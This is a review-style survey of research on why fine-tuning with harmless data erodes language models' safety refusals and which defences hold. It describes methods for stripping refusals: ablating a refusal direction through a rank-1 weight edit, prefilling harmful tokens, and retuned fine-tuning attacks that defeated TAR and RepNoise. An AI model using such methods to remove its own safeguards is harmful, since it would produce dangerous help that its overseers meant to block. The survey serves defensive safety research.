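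Across the 138 models, those whose compliance had risen more retained less separation (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within the models that had weakened, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median score of 0.39, and those it refused had a median of 0.62. The score does not fully predict refusal, however. The Alpaca version of Llama still declined a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, although the request's score had fallen to 0.30.

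Some of this change is unrelated to harm. A frozen probe for the length of the request also lost separation just before the answer, though it tracked refusals much less closely. The result at the request was also less clear when Cao and colleagues used requests from other collections. The probes were then weaker even in the aligned models, and where refusal had weakened, median retention at the request was 0.84, still higher than the 0.46 just before the answer.

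A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe for length also worked, but that doesn't show that the models refuse requests because they are long. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the fading signal causes compliance, which would require changing the signal and observing the behaviour. Given their result, a good explanation should account for why the distinction remains intact at the request but something weakens between there and the answer, and why this happens often with Alpaca but rarely with GSM8K.

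### Safety training may change only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests. The base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Models learn in pretraining that text starting with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

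Conversely, when the aligned model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. The KL divergence between the aligned and base models was also much larger at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones.

Ordinary safety training rarely covers what a model should do once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal when a request is harmful, it almost never produces a harmful answer whose later part could be scored.

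An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model can begin its response to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "1", as in the first step of a list. It gives each token a score s, and the probability of a refusal is

$$P(\text{"I"}) = \frac{e^{s_I}}{e^{s_I} + e^{s_1}}$$

Suppose also that an answer starting with "1" gives real help 97% of the time, and one starting with "I" never does. Fine-tuning moves each score by 2 and changes nothing else.

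| | Aligned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "I" | 4 | 2 |
| Score of "1" | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of starting with "I" | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| Probability of starting with "1" | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| Chance of help after "1" | 97% | 97% |
| Overall chance of a harmful answer | 4.6% | 70.9% |

The harmful instructions were equally available in both models. Fine-tuning changed only how likely the model was to start giving them. The change is sharper if the model always picks the most probable token, as in Cao and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning then takes the model from always refusing a request to always starting the list, and a tiny shift is enough to do this when the scores for refusing and starting the list are nearly equal.

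Harmless data can weaken refusals because safety training usually comes with training in politeness. An aligned model is very likely to open a helpful answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many customers' examples start directly with the content. The loss on the opening tokens is therefore high, and the first updates to the weights are large. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these updates also disturb the openings of refusals.

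Their measurements fit this. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps. Another 600 or so steps raised it only to 25.5%. Training on database queries showed the same pattern. In a separate test, they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the final rate of harmful answers after training on SAMSum was 3.8% instead of 23.4%. The same change did not help with openly harmful data (88.9% without it and 89.4% with it), which push the model towards harmful answers throughout training.

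This explanation fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the change occurs in the activations just before the answer, since the first token depends on them. But it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on some data leaves refusals intact. These activations changed a lot in every tuned model, including those that kept refusing, so disturbing the answer's opening isn't enough to weaken refusals, and the direction of the change must matter too.

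The depth of safety training also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a staged version of it. The staged version suppressed the text at positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly. A result from Llama 2 may therefore overstate how shallow safety training is in a model trained differently.

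### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the activations that controls refusal. For each of 13 open chat models, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions, averaged those for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}$$

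They did this at every layer and at each marker between the instruction and the answer, then kept the single difference that worked best as a control. Unlike a probe, r can be used to intervene. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along it:

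$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This made the models answer harmful requests. A permanent edit to the weights has the same effect, and it raised the success rate of harmful requests to Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B the rate after the edit was 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The change to each weight matrix has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA adapter has room for it.

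Cao and colleagues measured this direction in their tuned models. Just before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests along it was a median of 43% of its original size where refusal had weakened and 88% where it had held. At the last token of the request, the gap along the corresponding direction was 101% of its original size in both groups. Arditi and colleagues had shown that changing the refusal direction changes behaviour in aligned models, so the shrinking gap is a plausible cause of the lost refusals. Restoring the gap in a model tuned on harmless data would show whether the refusals return, but this experiment is missing.

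Later work suggests that describing refusal with one direction is a simplification. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. The directions for these sets differed, although those for safety and content policy were relatively close to each other.

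A small change along the refusal direction has a large effect on refusals, but this doesn't explain why training on recipes and travel tips would produce that change when training on school mathematics usually doesn't.

### A fragile pathway to the output

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that safety training builds a narrow pathway from the model's internal representation of harm to the words of a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disturbs this pathway in the last layers. Their main measurement is the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in the weights:

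$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Guo and colleagues used refusals as y to measure safety, and correct answers to science questions for comparison. The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Before any extra safety training, that direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. "Low-rank" here means that sensitivity is concentrated in this way, so a few kinds of weight change matter far more than the rest.

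Guo and colleagues then fully fine-tuned a model on 100 Alpaca examples. In one part of the final layer, the top sensitivity grew 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold in the science comparison. They also decoded the activations at each layer as if it were the last, to see which words the model was likely to start with. The signal for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and higher. This matches the invented example, where "1" overtakes "I" but "I" doesn't disappear.

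To test for a cause, they copied activations from the aligned model into the tuned one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words, but the model calculates the first word directly from that output, so copying it was almost certain to restore the preference. Copying earlier layers had a weaker effect. This result is more informative, and suggests that the tuned model's later layers can override the activations copied from the aligned model. But Cao and colleagues saw the loss begin between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model, so the last layers are probably not the only ones involved.

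Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one tuned model, which they take as a sign that its knowledge of harm had survived. But Qi, Panda and colleagues found that such openings also reduced harmful answers in base models, which had no safety training, so the frozen probes are much stronger evidence that this knowledge survived.

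Besides weakening refusals, the same kind of run lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The pathway account explains why small updates can weaken refusals so much, and it is consistent with the probe results showing that the representation of harm survives. But high sensitivity only means that pushing the model in some direction has a large effect. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, so their runs don't explain why task-style data usually push the model less in such a direction.

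### A pull back towards pretraining

Safety training uses far less text than pretraining, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes models elastic. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. From this they derive that a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

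$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}| \times \Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here |𝒟| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model fits it. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, although developers actually train on one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness.

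Researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Elasticity is compatible with the probe results. Cao and colleagues cite other work showing that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, so a model could return towards its pretrained behaviour and keep that distinction. But Ji and colleagues produced the rebound with unsafe data, which trains directly against safety. If any new training were enough, GSM8K should weaken refusals about as reliably as Alpaca. Elasticity also predicts a stronger rebound in bigger models, but the bigger models in Cao and colleagues' study did no worse. After LoRA on instruction-style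 data, Qwen3-32B ended with lower compliance than Qwen3-8B. These models differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model's weights change during harmless training. They fine-tuned a model on harmful data and called the resulting change in its weights a danger direction. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along a matching safety direction. A safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1.

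A model with a threshold, like the one in the invented example, would behave this way. But the damage doesn't always start slowly. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw most of it within ten steps. The danger direction may also capture more than danger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made it by training on example answers, as in the Dolly run, but made the safety direction by a different method, so some of the overlap could come from the shared training method.

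### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Fine-tuning on Alpaca usually weakens refusals and fine-tuning on GSM8K usually doesn't, so part of the explanation must lie in the data. Some researchers blame a minority of examples whose updates to the weights resemble those from harmful data. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least resemblance. The model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of requests, compared with 76.2% after training on a random 100. Refusals therefore weaken even without the examples that most resemble harmful data, though including those examples makes the damage worse.

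Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, looked instead at how closely the customer's data resemble the developer's safety data. They propose that when safety training covers a narrow range of text, fine-tuning on similar text can easily overwrite the protection. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did their own safety training of base Llama 2 models. They used refusals and other safe responses that were either most or least similar to the later fine-tuning data, as measured by the model's activations.

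The table shows the share of harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning, for models with 5,000 safety examples.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

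The least similar safety data always performed best here, by up to 10.3 points. But similarity is a minor factor, because fine-tuning the 7B model on Alpaca raised harmful answers from about 7% to at least 39.7% whichever safety data it had. Most of the gaps between safety datasets are also no larger than the gaps Cao and colleagues saw between training seeds. Random safety data sometimes did worse than the most similar data, which the similarity account doesn't predict.

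In a side result that may be more important, Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into clusters and found that fine-tuning on 100 requests for lists damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety more than fine-tuning on the 100 examples that most resembled harmful data. This fits the idea that the opening of a response matters, because training a model to begin with "1." directly changes its first token.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a different property of the data, namely whether the aligned model would have refused the training prompts. A harmless prompt can contain alarming words that trigger a refusal. If the customer's example pairs such a prompt with a normal answer, training replaces a refusal with an answer, as harmful data would. The model may learn this only for such prompts, or it may become less likely to refuse in general.

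One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary prompts with alarming keywords inserted and the harmless answers unchanged. With four keywords scattered through each prompt, the aligned model refused 91% of the prompts before training. After training, it failed to refuse 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the same four keywords in a block at the end, it refused 94% of the prompts before training but failed to refuse only 5% of the harmful requests afterwards. When the keywords were always in the same place, the model could learn to ignore that place without changing its other refusals. Scattering the keywords prevented this. A single scattered keyword triggered few refusals before training, and training on those prompts did little to weaken refusals.

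Another test used four versions of the prompts, each rewritten in full and paired with the same 100 harmless answers. The aligned model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four versions. After training on each version, the average harmfulness of its answers to AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 after training on the original prompts. Each experiment used one seed per condition, but only the prompts differed between conditions, so this is the most direct evidence that a property of harmless data can cause the loss of refusals.

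The result is also consistent with the probe findings, because a model can learn to refuse less without losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But it doesn't explain what happens with ordinary Alpaca data. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3% of a sample of these prompts, so there was little refusal for training to overwrite. Such data barely affected safety in Wang, Hu and colleagues' runs, but Cao and colleagues found a large loss of safety in the same model. The two teams used different training settings and scoring, and the most common case of harmless fine-tuning has no complete explanation until someone runs both setups side by side.

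## Which methods keep safety behaviour in place through fine-tuning?

Developers and providers can protect a model's refusals before, during or after a customer's fine-tuning. Which of these can work depends on who controls the training. An honest customer who might weaken refusals by accident has good reason to accept a safer training method or a repair afterwards. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants harmful answers can skip both, so only protection built into the weights could stop them. A dishonest customer of a hosted service controls only part of the process, because they choose the data but the provider runs the training.

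*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats accidental damage as an average-case problem and deliberate removal as a worst-case one. A method helps honest customers if the model still refuses harmful requests after most ordinary fine-tuning runs, but it stops a determined attacker only if the model still refuses them after the most damaging run the attacker can find.

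### Safety training that prepares for later updates

Ordinary safety training makes a model refuse with its current weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to make it refuse even after someone has changed them. Tamirisa and colleagues developed one such method, called TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Each round of training works like this:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, as an attacker would.
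2. Measure how strongly the copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave a copy that prefers refusals.
4. Penalise the original model for any change in how it handles harmless text.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give a loss that combines these steps:

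$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\, L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta)) \,\big] + \lambda \Big( L_{\text{benign}}(\theta) + \lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0} \rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here a is a simulated attack and a(θ) is the set of weights it produces. The first term is high when those weights favour harmful answers. L_benign is the usual fine-tuning loss on harmless text, h is the model's activations on that text, and θ₀ is the model before this training. The number λ sets how much the harmless text counts.

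Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It uses two gradients, g_harm and g_benign, which are the directions in which the loss on harmful and harmless text rises fastest. One small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size η, changes the loss on harmless text by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{benign}} \cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for ordinary text point in opposing directions. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary text. This effect is derived from an approximation that holds only for small changes near the starting weights.

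Rosati and colleagues took a third approach in *Representation Noising* (2024). Their method, RepNoise, aims to remove harmful information from the model altogether by pushing its activations on harmful text towards random noise.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Rosati and colleagues, who introduced RepNoise, reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues, who introduced TAR, claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

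Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated these tests on the released models and kept to fine-tuning, the kind of attack that both defences were supposed to withstand. For TAR, they used the version meant to remove knowledge about biological weapons and measured its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related biology. Guessing gives about 25%, which is what the protected model scored before any attack. Small changes to the tests produced very different results:

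- **Data order.** The original RepNoise code always presented the examples in the same order. With shuffled data and five seeds, the worst run at two learning rates was almost as harmful as the same attack on an unprotected model. For TAR, the best of five runs exceeded 60% accuracy under each of three attacks, two of which had originally failed completely.
- **Training software.** Running the same attacks with a widely used open-source training program made them more consistently successful.
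- **Learning rate schedule.** A smoother schedule reliably broke TAR. Under the original settings, the first steps had produced enormous gradients that disrupted training, and much of the apparent protection came from this disruption.
- **Prompt format.** Putting the test questions in the model's normal chat format raised the first TAR model's accuracy from about 25% to over 45%, so it still had much of the knowledge.

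TAR's developers then released a second version, which fixed the problem with the chat format but often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It solved 4.8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of requests in a general safety test, up from 4.3%.

Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also recovered much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. A company that tunes such a model on ordinary biology text could therefore undo the protection by accident.

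Rosati and colleagues had reported some of this fragility themselves in *Representation Noising*. At one learning rate, their defence lasted three passes through the data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. A developer can choose the seed when building the defence but can't control which seed an attacker uses.

Defences have done no better in later tests with more models and settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched over training settings for each pairing of model and attack. The defences built in during safety training largely failed. Kuo and colleagues also obtained harmful answers, without any fine-tuning, from models protected by TAR and SEAM.

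Qi, Wei and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a safe, which might certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. By that standard, RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some settings. But the evidence doesn't support releasing a dangerous model on the assumption that either method will keep its safeguards in place.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

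A model can't reveal knowledge it never acquired, so developers can also protect it by filtering its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A list of technical terms, which a language model drew up from 24,453 relevant documents, flags any text that contains at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass without further checks.
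2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those it judges to contain dangerous knowledge.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every pretraining document the list flags, which is 8.4% of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering the training text. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, and filtering caused no visible loss of general ability.

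Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text also left their scores on dangerous biology unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

These were base models without chat training, so the experiment measured knowledge rather than refusals. Filtering out virology would not stop a tuned model from writing a threatening letter, which takes no specialist knowledge. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also supplied the information.

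Even so, this is the strongest evidence here for protection against someone who controls the training. An attacker needs only a few examples to make a refusing model willing to help again, but has to teach the missing subject to a model whose training data was filtered. The same reasoning applies to copyrighted text, since a model can't recite a book if its training data contained no copy of it or long quotation from it.

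### Scoring a customer's examples before training

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the data first. A content filter removes examples with harmful text, such as bomb-making instructions, but misses ordinary recipes and lists that can also weaken safety behaviour. The risk comes from how an example changes a particular model's weights, which can't be determined from the text alone.

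Wang, Zhang and colleagues score this change directly. They use the danger and safety directions from their study of how weights move during harmless training. The method, SQSD, has three steps:

1. Calculate how one training step on the example would change each weight matrix.
2. Measure how far each change points along the danger direction and subtract how far it points along the safety direction.
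3. Add up the differences over all the matrices.

$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} - \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

Here z is the example, ΔW_m is its effect on matrix m, and the two V̂ are the directions scaled to length 1. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Without dividing by the size of the change, examples with short answers tend to score high whether or not they are risky.

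To test the scores, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by risk, formed five groups of 1,000 from highest to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table shows each model's harmful compliance after fine-tuning.

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
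| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Compliance fell at every step in 10 of the 12 tests, which included Llama 2 and a second danger direction. A model that simply rated how safe each example's text was often picked out the worst group, but it ordered the other groups poorly.

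Scores from one model partly carry over to another. When Qwen3-8B's scores were used to choose data for Qwen3-32B, compliance ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, even the safest group led to 28.0% compliance. A provider could use a small model to screen data for a larger one, but would still have to test the result.

These results seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that even the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data badly weakened refusals. However, Guo and colleagues ranked the examples differently and updated every weight, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA in their main tests. Removing risky examples may therefore be enough to preserve refusals with some training methods but not others.

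### Changing how the training runs

The ordinary fine-tuning loss contains no term for refusals, so the simplest remedy is to add one by mixing safety examples into the customer's data:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

L_safety is the same loss calculated on harmful requests paired with refusals. The Lisa method builds on this idea. BackdoorAlign, a variant for hosted models, puts a secret phrase before each safety example. The provider then adds the phrase to later requests to trigger the refusals.

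Another approach limits how much the start of an answer can change. Qi, Panda and colleagues, who found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, proposed this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

The fraction compares the probability of the customer's token in the tuned model with its probability in the aligned one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so each token has its usual influence on training. As a token becomes more probable, its influence shrinks, and β_t determines how quickly. With β_t at 2, a token's influence falls to 40% of normal when its probability has doubled, and to 2% when it has risen tenfold. With β_t at 0.1, the figures are 97% and 89%.

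Qi, Panda and colleagues set β_t higher for the first five tokens than for the rest. The model can then learn the body of the customer's answers almost normally, while the openings of its own answers stay close to those of the aligned model. The method is probably a poor fit for tasks where the whole answer is one or two words, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative.

A provider can also restrict which weights change, as LoRA does. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with ASAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, its harmful compliance was 6.2% and its MMLU score 68.6%.

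| Training method | Harmful compliance, 100 examples | Harmful compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 35.9% |

LoRA preserved refusals almost completely in the short training run, but much less in the long one. Cao and colleagues also saw the same model's refusals weaken after LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples. ASAM helped only a little here, though with 100 examples it roughly halved harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B. An honest customer should probably prefer LoRA to full fine-tuning, but can't rely on it alone.

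None of these methods stops someone who has the weights, because they can fine-tune with the ordinary loss instead. On a hosted service, the provider can impose the methods even when a customer uploads harmful data.

### Repairing the tuned model

Some repairs work on the difference between the tuned and aligned weights. If D is a harmful direction scaled to length 1, a provider can remove the part of the change ΔW that lies along it:

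$$\Delta W' = \Delta W - \langle \Delta W, D \rangle \, D$$

Other methods, such as Antidote, delete the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers. Others, such as DirectionAlign, reset some weights to their aligned values. It is hard to find changes that affect only safety. If part of what the customer wanted lies along D, the repair removes that too.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, instead trained the damaged model on a single refusal. They collected 256 harmful requests with refusals and looked for the example i that minimised

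$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{harmful}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_i\big) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{task}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where π_i is the model after repair with that example. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the aligned model did, and the second is small if it still does the customer's task as the tuned model did. (The full formula also has a term that helps the search.) The chosen example was a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal, and the repair consisted of ten passes over it.

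The table shows harmful compliance at each stage, with task scores before and after repair. SQL Create contains database queries.

| Model and tuning data | Aligned | Tuned | Repaired | Task score, tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAMSum | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL Create | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 → 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SQL Create | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 85.6 → 85.4 |
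| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL Create | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 99.2 → 99.1 |

The repair also worked after training on 100 harmful examples, which had raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance to 95.5%. OpenAI's service required at least ten examples for the repair, and using ten reduced GPT-4.1's harmful compliance from 12.4% to zero.

One example can do so much because different refusals push the weights in similar directions. Zhang, He and colleagues split the gradient of the safety example, g, into components ordered by strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest 20 accounted for 92% of its squared size. They could therefore repair a model by adding just those components:

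$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \eta \sum_{i=1}^{20} \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each u_i v_i^T is a rank-1 matrix with strength σ_i, η is the learning rate, and α sets the size of the repair. Twenty components seem far too few to teach a model to recognise harmful requests from scratch, so the repair is consistent with the earlier evidence that tuned models still recognise them.

Guo and colleagues similarly found that ten safety examples brought harmful compliance to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that fifty did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair usually reduced performance only slightly, but one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The choice of safety example also matters. After harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general refusal cut compliance from 95.2% to almost zero, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

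Task scores can stay high even if the repaired model has started refusing harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, so a customer should test for this separately.

Repair can also reduce a model's general ability or make it less safe. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) weakened the safety of open models, then tried to restore it with several training methods. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model, generally restored the most safety in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced its general ability. Gemma-2-9B had resisted most attempts to weaken it, and some repairs made it less safe. Repeated rounds of damage and repair left the models less capable. Someone who controls the weights can always weaken the model again, so repair protects only the copies that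 the repairer hands out or serves.

### Why published results are hard to compare

By 2025, researchers had published many of these defences, but Hossain and colleagues found that over 60% of 24 recent methods were each tested on a combination of datasets that nobody else used. They built SafeTuneBed so that researchers could run different methods on the same data with the same measurements.

Zhang, He and colleagues also compared methods on the same task, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries. The methods included Vaccine, which perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training to make refusals more robust to later shifts in those representations, and STAR-DSS, which adjusts the safety signal token by token during fine-tuning.

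| Method | When it acts | Harmful compliance | Task score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Limited first tokens | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
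| DirectionAlign | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| One-example repair | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

Repair does best in the table, but the researchers who developed the one-example method ran the comparison, and it covers one old model and one harmless task. Lisa's results can depend heavily on the setting. In this comparison, the model was slightly safer after Lisa than after ordinary fine-tuning. In SafeTuneBed's tests on harmless data, Lisa did worse than ordinary LoRA, with up to 39% of harmful requests succeeding, compared with 12% to 25% for LoRA and Vaccine. When 30% of the training data were harmful, Lisa did better. On Alpaca, it cut the success rate from 38.5% to 18.6%, while Vaccine made no difference.

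A customer with clean data and a provider worried about malicious uploads could therefore draw opposite conclusions about Lisa from the same benchmark. The results are also harder to interpret because SafeTuneBed counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is safe but unusually worded.

Chance can also change the ranking. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of one defence with identical settings. After harmful fine-tuning, the model refused 20% of test requests in one run and 40% in the other, a difference of two answers. The defence scored 72 overall in one run and 81 in the other, while a rival method scored 82. A single run with such a small test could therefore make the defence look clearly worse than its rival or practically equal to it.

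## How can copied training text be recognised in a model's output?

A tester looks for copying by comparing the model's output with a source text. Some overlap is almost certain, since any two English novels share many short phrases. A match is therefore evidence of memorisation only if nothing else explains it well.

Besides copying from training data, the two main explanations for a match between a model's output and a training text are chance and the prompt. A good language model will sometimes write the same few words as a book that was not in its training data, because those words are likely. If a user types the first line of a novel and asks the model to repeat it, a perfect copy is not evidence that the novel was in the training data. Requiring a long match mostly rules out chance, but the prompt has to be checked separately.

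### Why length matters

The probability that a model writes a particular run of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5. It will write the next five tokens correctly about 3% of the time, the next ten about 0.1%, and the next 50 about once in a quadrillion attempts.

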